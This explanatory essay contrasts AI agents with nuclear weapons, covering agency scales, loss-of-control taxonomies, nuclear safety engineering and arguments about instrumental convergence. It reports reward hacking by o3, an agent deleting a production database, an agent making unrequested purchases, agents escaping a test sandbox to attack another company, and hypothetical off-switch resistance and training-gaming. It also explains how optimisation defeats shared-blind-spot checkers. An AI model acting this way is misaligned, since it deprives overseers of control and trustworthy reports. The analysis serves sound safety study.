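# Why an advanced AI system might pursue harmful goals where a nuclear weapon cannot: agency, optimisation and loss of control

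## What separates an AI agent from a tool

An AI agent is a software system that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards an objective, observing the results as it goes. A tool does only what its user sets it to do. Some AI safety researchers argue that a capable enough agent could choose steps that injure people and could resist attempts to stop it. A nuclear weapon can do neither. Other researchers regard AI as a tool whose goals are those of the people using it.

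Since at least 2023, the historian Yuval Noah Harari has publicly contrasted AI with inventions that cannot make decisions, usually using the atom bomb as his example. Taylor (2023), in *‘Sapiens’ author says AI is an alien threat*, reports his speech at a London festival that September. "Atom bombs could not make decisions," Harari told the audience; a human decided to bomb Hiroshima. He still called AI a tool then, the first in history to make decisions by itself. He had stopped calling it a tool by the time he discussed his book *Nexus* with Gardels in *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*. There he argued that people who invent an atom bomb decide which cities to bomb, whereas an AI begins to make such decisions itself, including which new AIs to develop. La Razón's *Yuval Noah Harari, historiador y tecnólogo* reports a similar remark, that a bomb does not walk around and decide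 to detonate itself.

Infobae's *Yuval Noah Harari* (2026) summarises a July 2026 interview in which Harari said that a knife cannot decide whether to wound someone or cut a salad, while an armed drone with AI on board can pick its own targets. He added that people who clear a forest to build a city tell the animals to leave, and that an AI might treat people the same way if it needed more electricity for computing.

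Much depends on what "decide" means. A system that worked out for itself that it needed a power station would be deciding in quite a different sense from bank software that turns down a loan. Critics reply to Harari that people still choose the goals and grant the authority to act. The way current agents are built gives the word a more exact meaning.

### How an agent works

An AI agent is built around a model, a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turns an input such as text into an output. On its own, a model only produces outputs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers add tools such as a memory, a web browser and control of a computer, along with code that connects these tools to the model. These additions are usually called scaffolding.

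Suppose a user asks an agent to find out why a shop's website has slowed down and to fix it. The scaffolding passes the request to the model along with a list of the available tools. The model produces text that includes a command, such as one to open the server's error log. The scaffolding runs the command and adds the result to the model's next input. The model then produces another command based on that result, and this repeats until the output marks the job as finished or the agent reaches a limit on time or cost. Many current models also write out intermediate reasoning before they act, which helps them break a large task into small ones.

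When a user asks an AI agent to fix a website, nobody writes out the steps between the request and the answer. The agent chooses them, in the sense that no programmer listed the commands in advance and a different server log would have led to different ones. How much this choice matters depends on what the agent has permission to do. If it can only read the log, it can diagnose the fault but not fix it. Permission to change the server also lets it repair the site or wreck it.

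The model gets its abilities from training, and the first large stage is pre-training. Developers expose the model to billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio. A language model is trained to predict the next fragment of text, and each time a prediction is wrong, a training algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the same error less likely. The run takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a "base model" that has learned grammar, facts, programming languages and a good deal about how people plan and persuade, since all of this helps to predict what people write. Engineers do not program these abilities by hand. *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the inner workings of models as still poorly understood, so developers cannot simply identify a model's abilities by inspecting its weights.

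In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model produces an output, a person or a program scores it, and the algorithm adjusts the weights so that high-scoring outputs become more frequent. The score may be based on human preferences between answers or on an automatic check, such as whether a sum is right or code passes its tests. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) gives the standard mathematical form, in which the learner maximises its cumulative reward over time. In the simplest case, this is the sum r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T over the T steps of a task. Because the learner maximises the total, an early step that earns nothing can still become more frequent if it leads to a large reward later. This training can therefore produce long chains of useful action, and it strengthens any behaviour that raised the score, including behaviour the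 developers did not intend.

### Objectives, goals and harm

An objective is what people tell a system to achieve, or what they score it on in training, whereas a goal is an outcome that the system's behaviour reliably steers towards. Optimisation is the search among possible actions or designs for those that score highest on some measure. Training is a search over a model's weights, and an agent may carry out a second search, over plans, while it works. Engineers optimise a warhead's design too, but the finished warhead does not carry out any search itself.

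The goal an AI system pursues can differ from its training objective, and the objective can differ from what its developers intended. *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment illustrating each problem. In the first, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had met the objective in every training case while pursuing something else, an error known as goal misgeneralisation. In the second, feedback from human evaluators made AI systems better at convincing the evaluators that an answer was correct, without making their answers correct more often. The objective was at fault because approval was a poor measure of correctness. Both problems can lead to misalignment, in which a system pursues goals its developers did not intend.

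A harmful goal is an outcome that damages people. Having such a goal does not require malice, feelings or consciousness. People can clear a forest to build a city, for example, without hating the animals that live there. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat agency in general the same way, since a robot may find its way round a room and do complicated work there without having humanlike beliefs about the room. There is disagreement about what evidence would show that a given system has a goal, even in this minimal sense.

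### Agency comes in degrees

Some AI systems are neither clearly tools nor clearly agents. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, of Carnegie Mellon University and Google DeepMind, compared seven definitions of an agent from computer science and identified four properties, grading each from 0 to 5.

Autonomy is the capacity to act without outside direction. One scale for measuring it is adapted from the one engineers use for self-driving cars. At level 0, a system acts only as its user dictates, and at level 5, it performs every task with no oversight. ChatGPT-3.5, a plain chatbot, is rated level 2 because a person has to start each task and check the output. A Waymo driverless car is rated level 4.

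Efficacy combines how much a system can change its surroundings with how much those surroundings matter. A simulation counts least, a setting where people carry out the system's suggestions counts more, and the physical world counts most. AlphaGo, Google's Go-playing program, scores 1 because it can affect only a game. The Waymo car, which moves among pedestrians, scores 4.

AlphaGo scores 2 on goal complexity because it has a single aim, winning, although achieving it is complicated. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model with access to tools, scores 4 because it can split a request into subgoals and balance them. A system at level 5 would generate new goals without limit. The last property, generality, is the range of tasks a system can handle. AlphaGo scores 1 on generality and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 3.

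These grades are the two researchers' judgements, not measurements, and all four systems they graded are old by 2026 standards. The scales are still useful for sorting out Harari's examples. He cites AlphaGo, which beat a world champion at Go in 2016, as proof that AI does more than follow orders, because it found a way of playing outside the known strategies. It did, but it could act only within the game. A nuclear weapon can destroy a city, yet it would score 0 for both autonomy and goal complexity, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel hold that a thing with no goal is not an agent. Danger and agency are therefore separate properties, and the fear about advanced AI concerns systems that would rank high on both.

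A system's position on the scales can also change without new training. The same model's efficacy rises when a developer connects it to a browser or a bank account. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel regard full autonomy as undesirable because the user loses control. They make an exception for systems whose reach is wholly contained, whose capabilities are significantly limited and whose alignment is robust.

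### What loss of control means

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "loss of control" only for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. Based on evidence published before December 2025, it judges that the systems of the time lacked the capabilities for this but were improving in relevant areas. The 2025 edition separated active from passive loss of control, and *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) explains the difference.

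In passive loss of control, people hand important decisions to AI systems, out of trust or because competitors are doing so, until the decisions become too complex or opaque for anyone to oversee. This can happen without any system resisting oversight. Harari, for example, thinks AI systems could control the global financial system within five to ten years if the rules change, using instruments that people cannot follow. In active loss of control, a system behaves in ways that evade or oppose human oversight. Someone may have designed it to do so, or the behaviour may have emerged from training without anyone intending it, which has no counterpart in a bomb.

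Uuk and colleagues also distinguish control from alignment. A system that robustly pursues what its developers intend will stay controllable, but strong enough safeguards may also keep a misaligned system under control and prevent its bad goals from causing a catastrophe.

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) reports no agreement on how bad things must get before the phrase "loss of control" applies, and proposes three degrees. It ranks events by severity (how many people suffer, and how much) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm).

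- **Deviation** causes some harm and is easy to stop. One coding system deleted a company's entire production database despite an instruction to change nothing. OpenAI's agent Operator bought goods without asking, when the user had told it only to find the cheapest option.
- **Bounded loss of control** does great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. In one published scenario an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, hospitals and ports slow to a crawl, and engineers recover the systems slowly by taking them offline.
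- **Strict loss of control** is permanent and as severe as harm can be. Human extinction is the main example.

Stix and colleagues count an incident as deviation rather than loss of control if it causes less than about $1.4 billion of economic damage, a threshold they took from a US government risk assessment and adjusted for inflation. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is worded more loosely. It refers to humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", which, read literally, could include the deleted database.

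Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios of lost control, only 12 of them concrete enough for a cost estimate. Eight of the 12 were bounded, and the other four ended in extinction. Their scheme is useful, but the evidence for it is thin. For want of better data, they used the same cost estimate for severity and persistence, so the two measures cannot vary independently in their results. They also left out human disempowerment because its cost was too uncertain to estimate. This is a large omission, because one of the central fears is that people will survive but permanently lose the ability to decide what happens to them.

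### How experts divide

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tried to find out what lies beneath the disagreement ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe). Field emailed 1,090 people, most of them authors of papers at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. The sample came to 111, a response rate of roughly 10%. About two thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers. They rated nine statements, drawn from 42 earlier interviews with AI experts, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Five of the nine bear on tools and agents:

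| Statement, shortened | Share agreeing | Safety researchers, mean | Academics, mean | Industry, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
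| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Respondents who agreed with any of the first three statements tended to agree with the other two, and Field calls this cluster "AI as a controllable tool". The last two statements belong to a rival cluster, "AI as an uncontrollable agent". Field clusters the answers but does not count how many people belong to each camp. The camps also overlap. Since 77% wanted researchers to be concerned and 43% called the risks overstated, at least about a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both. The professions differ most clearly on the off switch and the size of the risk, and hardly at all on whether self-preservation drives will emerge.

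Field suspects that scepticism may stem more from unfamiliarity with the safety literature than from disagreement with it. In the survey, 63% of respondents had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard of it. This is the claim that certain means, such as staying in operation and gaining resources, serve almost any final goal. Respondents who knew the idea better were less inclined to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was −0.23, which accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers. People who already worry about AI also have more reason to read about it, which could explain some of the correlation. Field also gave each respondent a short passage to read, but opinions barely changed, regardless of the passage. At most about ten respondents were safety researchers, and most of them came from the fellowship programme in which Field ran the survey, so replacing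 a few of them could change the group's averages considerably. The survey is good evidence that both outlooks exist among experts, but it can't reliably show how common each one is.

The arguments have developed into three main positions. Some hold that a capable enough system with almost any goal would tend to take control from people, because control helps to achieve nearly everything else. Others don't expect systems to pursue a single goal this way, but argue that the varied and poorly understood tendencies left by training could still make them dangerous. A third group rejects both views and argues that AI remains a tool, however capable, and that the goals to worry about are those of the people who build and use it.

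## Where the contrast with a nuclear weapon holds and where it fails

People in all three camps can agree that a nuclear weapon has no goals. Whether that makes it easier to control than an AI agent depends on how engineers and armed forces stop weapons from going off. Their calculations assume that safeguards fail by accident, but an AI system that searches for the highest score can get past a safeguard because doing so raises its score.

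### How people keep a warhead under control

US nuclear forces follow the "always/never" rule: a weapon must always work when the President orders its use and must never detonate otherwise. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of its handbook on nuclear weapons, describes the measures meant to ensure the "never" part. "Use control" is meant to stop people from deliberately using a weapon without authority, while safety design is meant mainly to prevent accidents.

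Only the President can order a US nuclear launch, according to a Congressional Research Service briefing. The President confirms their identity with codes on a card and sends the order to the Pentagon and the command that runs the nuclear forces. Neither Congress nor the military can overrule it. Officers may question whether an order is lawful, but doing so is more likely to change the order than to stop it.

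Missile, submarine and bomber crews cannot use their nuclear weapons without a code sent from outside. Some weapons also carry a permissive action link, a lock that blocks arming or launch until someone enters the right code. Whenever anyone has access to a weapon, at least two trained people must be present, each able to spot a wrong action by the other.

Launch codes can't help when a bomber crashes. The US standard for accidents dates from March 1968, when Carl Walske, who chaired the committee linking the military with the Atomic Energy Commission, set limits on the chance of an accidental nuclear detonation. Wolfgang (2012), in *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme*, reproduces them:

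- In normal storage and operation, the chance must not exceed one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime.
- In a crash, a fire or another abnormal event, the chance must not exceed one in a million per accident.

A detonation counts as nuclear if it releases more energy than four pounds of TNT. For an arsenal of 10,000 weapons, the one-in-a-billion limit would allow about a 1 in 100,000 chance of a detonation over the weapons' lifetimes. Both limits concern faulty components in a weapon that has not received the signal preparing it for arming. They don't cover a person who arms one on purpose.

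Earlier proposals allowed much higher risks. Weaver's *One in a Million, Given the Accident* describes a Defense Department study that assumed the public would accept accidental nuclear explosions about as often as major earthquakes. The study recommended a maximum risk of one in 100,000 per year for hydrogen bombs and one in 125 per year for atomic bombs.

### Why independent safeguards multiply

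To meet Walske's limits, engineers at Sandia National Laboratories, where Weaver and Wolfgang worked, developed a design that encloses the parts needed for detonation in a barrier against stray electricity. Arming signals pass through the barrier at gateways called strong links. These are tough switches that open only on a particular pattern of long and short pulses, chosen because lightning or a short circuit is extremely unlikely to produce it. Any other pattern locks the switch in its safe position. A person has to enter one of the patterns, which is not stored in the weapon. Another strong link typically opens only when sensors detect the motion of a real flight.

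Engineers can show by testing that a switch fails less than once in a thousand accidents, but nobody could show that it fails less than once in a million. Wolfgang estimates that such a test would need tens or hundreds of thousands of parts, more than the laboratories would ever make for the weapons. Engineers instead put two switches in series. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail in the same accident is less than 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. A third switch of the same quality lowers it to less than one in a billion.

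The multiplication is valid only if whatever defeats one safeguard leaves the others as reliable as before. A long fuel fire breaks this condition because it can soften both strong links. The designers therefore added a weak link, a component that the weapon needs to detonate and that heat destroys early. Wolfgang compares a strong link and a weak link to a steel combination lock and an ice cream bar in the same fire. The ice cream melts long before the lock gives way, just as the weak link fails and disables the weapon before the strong links fail. Weaver warns that independence is harder to achieve in more complex designs.

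### Goldsboro, 1961

An accident seven years before Walske's letter had shown how badly the multiplication can go wrong. On 24 January 1961, a B-52 bomber carrying two hydrogen bombs broke apart over Goldsboro, North Carolina. One bomb came down by parachute and landed almost intact. Parker Jones, a Sandia engineer, later wrote that it had four safety mechanisms and that the break-up and fall had damaged or activated three of them. The fourth, a "simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch", was still set to safe. Jones added that other weapons had flown with this kind of switch already enabled, because of shorted wires or human error.

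The National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014) draws on Sandia's investigation from the month after the crash. As the aircraft broke up, it pulled out safety pins that a person would normally have had to remove, which started the arming sequence. The second bomb fell without a parachute, so its high-voltage battery never came on. The impact turned its switch to the armed position but also broke the contacts needed for a detonation.

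If each of the three mechanisms that failed on the first bomb had a 1 in 100 chance of failing in a crash, and the failures were independent, all three would fail together in one crash in a million. At Goldsboro, the failures were not independent, because a single event caused all three.

The lack of any accidental nuclear detonation since then is weaker evidence than it seems. Wolfgang counts 32 US nuclear weapon accidents. If each had carried a 5% risk of a nuclear explosion, there would still have been about a 19% chance that none of them caused one. In several of the early accidents, the nuclear core was not in the bomb. Sandia's safety department similarly judged in the late 1960s that there had been too few accidents to support any meaningful probability. Confidence in the "one in a million" figure rests on physical tests, computer models and the argument for independence. By 1990 only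 half of the US stockpile had the newer safety design.

### A search does not fail at random

A modern warhead responds to its surroundings. It can sense that it is in flight, and some weapons destroy their own critical parts if someone tampers with them. But its designers fixed each response in advance, and the warhead doesn't compare ways of reaching a result. A fire that threatens the warhead also doesn't search for a way past a strong link, a safety device that helps prevent accidental detonation.

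An AI agent may do something close to this. For example, the agent from earlier, whose user wants a shop's website to run faster, might consider many plans and carry out the one that scores highest on page speed. Most of the plans would be harmless, such as compressing the images, but one in 10,000 might delete the shop's order history, which would make the pages load faster than any harmless plan could.

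An agent that picked a plan at random would delete the orders 0.01% of the time. If it instead picks the best of *n* plans, it avoids deleting them only if all *n* plans are harmless. Each plan is harmless with probability 0.9999, so the agent picks a harmful one with probability 1 − 0.9999ⁿ.

| Number of plans compared | Chance that the agent picks a harmful one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 100 | about 1% |
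| 10,000 | about 63% |
| 50,000 | about 99.3% |

Warhead designers multiply the small chances that each switch will fail, which makes it very unlikely that all of them will. The same rule works against safety here, because each plan's chance of being harmless is slightly below one, and multiplying many such chances makes it very unlikely that every plan will be harmless. The share of harmful plans is the same in the top and bottom rows, but a better search is more likely to find one.

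This effect depends on how the plans are scored. If harmful plans scored no better than harmless ones on average, the agent would choose a harmful plan 0.01% of the time, however many plans it compared. The effect appears when harmful plans tend to score higher and the score does not count the harm.

A large enough penalty can stop the agent from choosing a harmful plan. Say that harmless plans score between 60 and 100 points and that deleting the orders scores 110. A 5-point penalty for lost data leaves the deletion at 105, still the highest score, so every figure in the table stays the same. A 60-point penalty lowers it to 50, below every harmless plan. The agent would then choose it from 100 plans only if all 100 were harmful, which has a probability of 1 in 10⁴⁰⁰. With the larger penalty, searching harder makes the agent safer than picking at random. But somebody has to foresee the harm,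 detect it and give it enough weight.

The model is crude because agents don't usually draw up thousands of independent plans, and good training can make harmful plans much rarer than 1 in 10,000. But training is also a search, so selection can happen even if the finished agent considers only one plan.

### What a search does to safeguards

Adding a safeguard helps, though less than the warhead arithmetic suggests. If a checker blocks 999 of every 1,000 harmful plans, the harmful plans that pass make up one in 10 million of the total. When the agent searches 50,000 plans and picks the best one that passes, its choice is harmful only about 0.5% of the time, down from 99.3% without the checker. If the agent can search 10 million plans, the figure rises to 63%.

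A second checker of the same quality would cut the figure from 63% to about 0.1%, as long as its mistakes were independent of the first one's. If both checkers missed exactly the same plans, the figure would stay at 63%. Two checkers built from similar AI models could well share blind spots. A search that rewards getting past the checkers selects the plans that exploit a shared weakness, whereas in a warhead such a weakness matters when an accident happens to expose it.

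Nuclear forces face a similar problem with human intruders, and they don't rely on multiplied failure rates to deal with it. The Department of Defense sets out a sequence of measures to deter, detect, delay, deny and defeat anyone who tries to reach a weapon, and it tests them in exercises that pit one force against another. It also screens the people who work with the weapons and keeps reassessing them. An agent that looks for ways round a restriction is more like an intruder than a fire, so these security measures are the better guide. They carry over only partly, because a base can try to keep intruders out altogether, while a company that wants an agent to repair its website has to give the agent access.

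### Catastrophe does not require a goal

A nuclear chain reaction needs enough fissile material in the right arrangement, and nothing in it steers towards an outcome. The 1918 influenza virus killed tens of millions of people without aiming at anything.

Selection does not require a goal. When a patient takes an antibiotic, a few bacteria may survive because of a chance mutation, and their descendants take over. The population becomes resistant even though no bacterium was aiming for resistance. Doctors treat tuberculosis with several drugs at once because a bacterium is very unlikely to have independent mutations against all of them, which is much the same reason that Sandia uses several switches. Failures can therefore be selected rather than random even in things without goals. An agent, however, may model an obstacle and plan a way round it before trying anything, while bacteria adapt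 by trial and error.

### People run the arsenal

Comparing an AI agent with a bomb in storage leaves out most of what makes nuclear weapons dangerous. The people and organisations that run nuclear arsenals have goals, work under pressure and make mistakes.

On 26 September 1983, the Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, doubted that a real attack would begin with so few and reported the warning as a false alarm. He was right. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the satellites' sensors. The protection that night came from Petrov's judgement, not from the bombs' inability to make decisions, and another officer might have judged differently.

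A US president could face the same problem. Missiles from Russia would take around 30 minutes to arrive, and those from submarines might take half as long. The Congressional Research Service cites estimates that this would leave the president less than 10 minutes to decide. Critics of rapid launch point out that the United States received several false warnings during the Cold War. Defenders reply that a president can wait for better information and would be unlikely to read an ambiguous signal as an all-out attack.

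AI could make nuclear launch decisions harder without taking them over. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that political leaders won't hand a launch decision to a machine because they trust their own judgement too much. It predicts that the danger will come from people misled by AI-generated deception or hurried by new weapons. AI-guided missiles that manoeuvre around sensors, for example, could cut the time for a decision to under ten minutes. The claim that leaders will never delegate is a political forecast, but even if it is right, people could still be misled or hurried into a launch.

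Organisations also make choices that resemble a badly designed score. Every extra safety switch on a warhead is another part that could stop it from working in a war. When Sandia's engineers wanted to add sensing devices to missile warheads in the late 1950s, the Army objected that the devices would make the weapons less reliable. In its 1959 safety study, Sandia accepted that keeping weapons ready for use meant "playing percentages" with accidents. Nobody wanted an accidental explosion, but for years the armed forces gave readiness more weight than the engineers thought wise.

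### Critics of the nuclear analogy

Most critics of the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons object to it for reasons unrelated to agency. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) lists ten features that belong only to AI, including its falling cost, its open availability and the leading role of private companies, but the ability to act without an order is not among them.

Klyman and Piliero's main point about control is that AI has no separate peaceful and harmful modes. A nuclear power station can run without the steps needed to make bomb material, but an AI system that helps scientists develop drugs might also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin. They add that people can cheaply remove a model's guardrails by training it further on dangerous data.

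Jason Matheny, a former US deputy national security adviser, has called for a "permissive action link for AI", named after the code locks on nuclear weapons, but the idea is difficult to apply to AI. Such a lock suits a warhead because the warhead has one dangerous function, which nobody needs in peacetime. An AI model does harm with the same abilities that make it useful, so locking them away would disable the product. A permissive action link also only keeps out people without the code, so it would not stop an agent that an authorised user had started and that then chose a harmful plan.

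Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, argue that AI is a general-purpose technology, not a weapon. They stress that people can copy software indefinitely, whereas bombs depend on scarce plutonium or enriched uranium. This is a good reason to expect a stolen model to be harder to recover than a stolen warhead, since taking back one copy leaves the others in use. Their argument is weaker against worries about agency, because people can use a general-purpose technology to build agents.

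A September 2026 commentary in War on the Rocks applies to advanced AI the military idea of "surety", which means that weapons are safe, secure and under positive control. Armed forces lock nuclear weapons away, while AI companies make money by spreading their models widely. The commentary describes how OpenAI's agents got out of a supposedly sealed test environment in July 2026 and attacked the company Hugging Face to obtain information for their task. It concludes that surety looks much easier to achieve for nuclear weapons than for AI. It still holds the people at OpenAI responsible for the inadequate barriers, which is compatible with regarding the agents as tools.

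Nuclear weapons do not set a high standard for safety, either. Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Companies Could Learn Safety Lessons from the History of Nuclear Weapons* observes that nuclear technology was easier to control because states, not private firms, developed it, and that accidents still happened. The bombs in the Goldsboro accident, for example, were in military hands throughout.

Elon Musk has said that AI poses a "significantly higher risk" than nuclear weapons. A bomb's lack of goals isn't enough to support this claim, because danger depends on how much harm something could do and how likely that harm is, and a lack of goals determines neither. The United States alone has about 3,700 warheads, which could destroy cities. For AI to be the greater danger, a system would have to acquire a harmful goal, be able to act on it at a vast scale and get past the people trying to stop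 it. Having goals could also make an AI system safer, because one that reliably steered away from harm could respond to an accident its designers hadn't imagined, while a warhead has only the protections its engineers gave it.

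## The view that capable goal-seekers would take control from people

The classical argument for fearing AI is that a capable enough system would tend to take control from people, almost regardless of its goal. Stephen Omohundro, Nick Bostrom, Stuart Russell, Eliezer Yudkowsky and others developed this argument.

On this view, high intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals, and training may produce goals that nobody intended. Almost any goal gives a system a reason to stay switched on, keep that goal from being changed and gather resources. People may want to switch the system off or want the resources for themselves, and a system much more capable than they are would win the conflict.

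### The chess robot and the off switch

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Omohundro predicted that a powerful enough chess robot would resist anyone who tried to unplug it, copy itself onto other machines and steal resources. In a talk on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he called any system intelligent if it takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal, whether engineers build it from neural networks or theorem provers.

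Suppose the robot can expect to win 10,000 more games if it keeps running, and there is a 1% chance that its owner will switch it off before the first one. If it leaves the switch alone, it wins 9,900 games on average. If it spends the time of five games disabling the switch, it wins 9,995. A robot that always takes the action with the most expected wins will therefore disable the switch, even if it has no fear of death. But leaving the switch alone could score higher if disabling it took the time of 200 games, or if a failed attempt would lead the owner to scrap the robot.

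In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), Omohundro wrote that his nine-year-old nephew understood this logic easily, though very smart people kept arguing against it. Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, makes the same point in his 2019 book *Human Compatible* with the example of a robot sent to fetch coffee, which it can't do if it has been switched off.

The same reasoning applies to more than the off switch. Reprogramming the chess robot to play draughts would reduce its future chess wins, so the robot has a reason to prevent the change. More computing time would improve its moves, so it has a reason to take computing time from other users. Omohundro called these tendencies "drives". *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) says that a system will act on them unless something explicitly contradicts them, which leaves room for designers to counteract them.

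Omohundro doubted that designers could do this one rule at a time. He argued that if a system could serve its goal by changing its own code, it would treat any barrier to doing so as a problem to solve. A system with a built-in aversion to editing itself might build a second system to do the forbidden calculations. This is the most extreme case of a search finding a way around a safeguard. Critics dispute Omohundro's assumption that capable systems would come to act as if they were maximising one consistent score.

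### Different goals, similar means

Four years later, Bostrom (2012), a philosopher then at Oxford, separated the argument into two claims in *The Superintelligent Will*. One, which he called the orthogonality thesis, is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. He allowed some exceptions. A very simple system might lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

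Orthogonality means that many combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not that they are all equally likely or equally easy to build, as Bostrom says. He uses it to rule out the hope that a clever enough machine would automatically be wise or kind. He also thought a superintelligence that cares only about calculating the digits of pi would probably be easier to build than one that values human welfare. But he was writing in 2012, before large language models, and training on vast amounts of human writing makes a machine that cares only about pi a less natural result than it seemed then.

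The other claim is instrumental convergence, which Bostrom developed from Omohundro's drives. An AI whose only final goal was to calculate digits of pi would calculate more of them if it kept running, kept that goal, reasoned better, had better technology and controlled more matter and energy. The same things would help an AI count more grains of sand or make more paperclips. Someone who knew nothing about a system's final goal could therefore still predict some of what it would try to get.

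Even a modest goal may not be safe. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could keep using resources to recheck the count, becoming slightly more certain each time. It would go on for ever only if checking had no downside for it and it had nothing better to do, so even a small built-in penalty for using resources would eventually stop it. Bostrom also notes that an agent with equally powerful rivals may not find expansion worthwhile, and that one that needs others to trust it may have a reason to change its own goals. His strongest predictions concern a superintelligence that faces no serious opposition.

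A system whose final goal was to compute digits of pi could use the matter people are made of, and people might try to switch it off. It would cooperate with them for as long as cooperation produced more digits. If it came to expect more digits from destroying humanity, Bostrom writes, its behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn". Years of good behaviour would therefore be poor evidence of a system's final goal, because a system that only needed people would have behaved the same way as one that cared about them.

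Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, compares a misaligned AI with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up and hard to stop from spreading. But contamination does not try to spread or work against the people cleaning it up. Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, fears AI systems that would do both, and with more intelligence than the people trying to contain them.

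Carlsmith treats instrumental convergence as an empirical claim that could turn out false for particular systems. Suppose engineers build an AI to supply electricity to two towns, but a flaw in its objective makes it supply only town A during certain storms. The residents of town B may suffer badly, but humanity is in no danger. The danger to humanity begins if the AI breaks into other computers to plan town A's supply better, or resists the engineers who come to correct it. Training might teach a system never to consider such plans. Carlsmith worries that a system with an accurate picture of the world would have to keep passing over plans that would help it, which he calls "a delicate dance".

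An early experiment shows the mechanism on a small scale. OpenAI trained two teams of simulated players at hide-and-seek and rewarded them only for staying hidden or for finding the hiders. The hiders learned to barricade themselves in with blocks. When the seekers began using ramps to get over them, the hiders learned to lock the ramps away first. Neither team was rewarded for using blocks or ramps, but control of them decided who won. The game was simple, though, and the researchers had given the players no reason to leave the ramps alone.

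Critics object that most people have goals and don't try to take over the world. Carlsmith answers that this reflects their circumstances as much as their nature. Few people devote their lives to starting a billion-dollar company, because the chance of success is low and the effort enormous, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. An AI system that could gain power that easily might take it. Carlsmith grants that people also have scruples, so the argument still needs a reason to expect that an AI would lack them. Alexander Turner and others have tried to prove a mathematical version of instrumental convergence, but critics dispute how much their theorems show.

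### How a system could acquire a goal nobody wanted

The classical argument relies on two ways that developers can mistakenly build an AI with a wrong goal, such as one that puts calculating the digits of pi above human life.

Developers may reward the wrong thing. Carlsmith recounts an example that OpenAI published in 2016, in which researchers trained a program to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for hitting green blocks along the course. The program learned to drive in circles, hitting the same blocks repeatedly, and did not finish the race. Russell imagines the same mistake with a superintelligent system that people ask to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Within weeks it gives everyone tumours, because this is the fastest way to run the medical trials.

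Much more capable models still exploit faulty scores. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the AI testing organisation METR, describes several cases. In one, METR asked OpenAI's model o3 to make a program run faster. In one attempt, o3 wrote code that searched the scoring program's memory for the correct answer, which the scorer had already worked out, and returned it without doing the calculation. This is reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the work the score was supposed to measure. When METR asked o3 about such methods, it disavowed them, so it could tell that users did not want them.

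Goal misgeneralisation can produce a wrong goal even when the reward is right. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) cites a 2022 experiment in which researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys. Suppose a training level has two keys and six chests. An agent whose goal is to collect keys and an agent whose goal is to open chests will both pick up the two keys and open two chests, so they earn the same reward. The two goals lead to different behaviour on a level with many keys and few chests, where the trained agent kept collecting keys and ignored the chests.

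A better score would have fixed the boat program but not the problem with the keys, where the score already measured what the researchers wanted. More varied training levels might have helped with the keys. However, nobody can train a system on every situation it will meet, least of all one in which it could successfully take power.

Carlsmith gives several reasons to expect more goals like the keys. A stand-in for the real objective is often simpler to learn and can bring faster feedback. Evolution favoured people who passed on their genes, but it produced people who want things such as sex and status, and who use contraception. A system with almost any long-term goal, if it understood its position, would also have a reason to behave well in training so that its developers would release it. Good behaviour would then be compatible with many goals besides the intended one. *A Review of the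 Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) therefore adds to Carlsmith's argument the precondition that some systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use.

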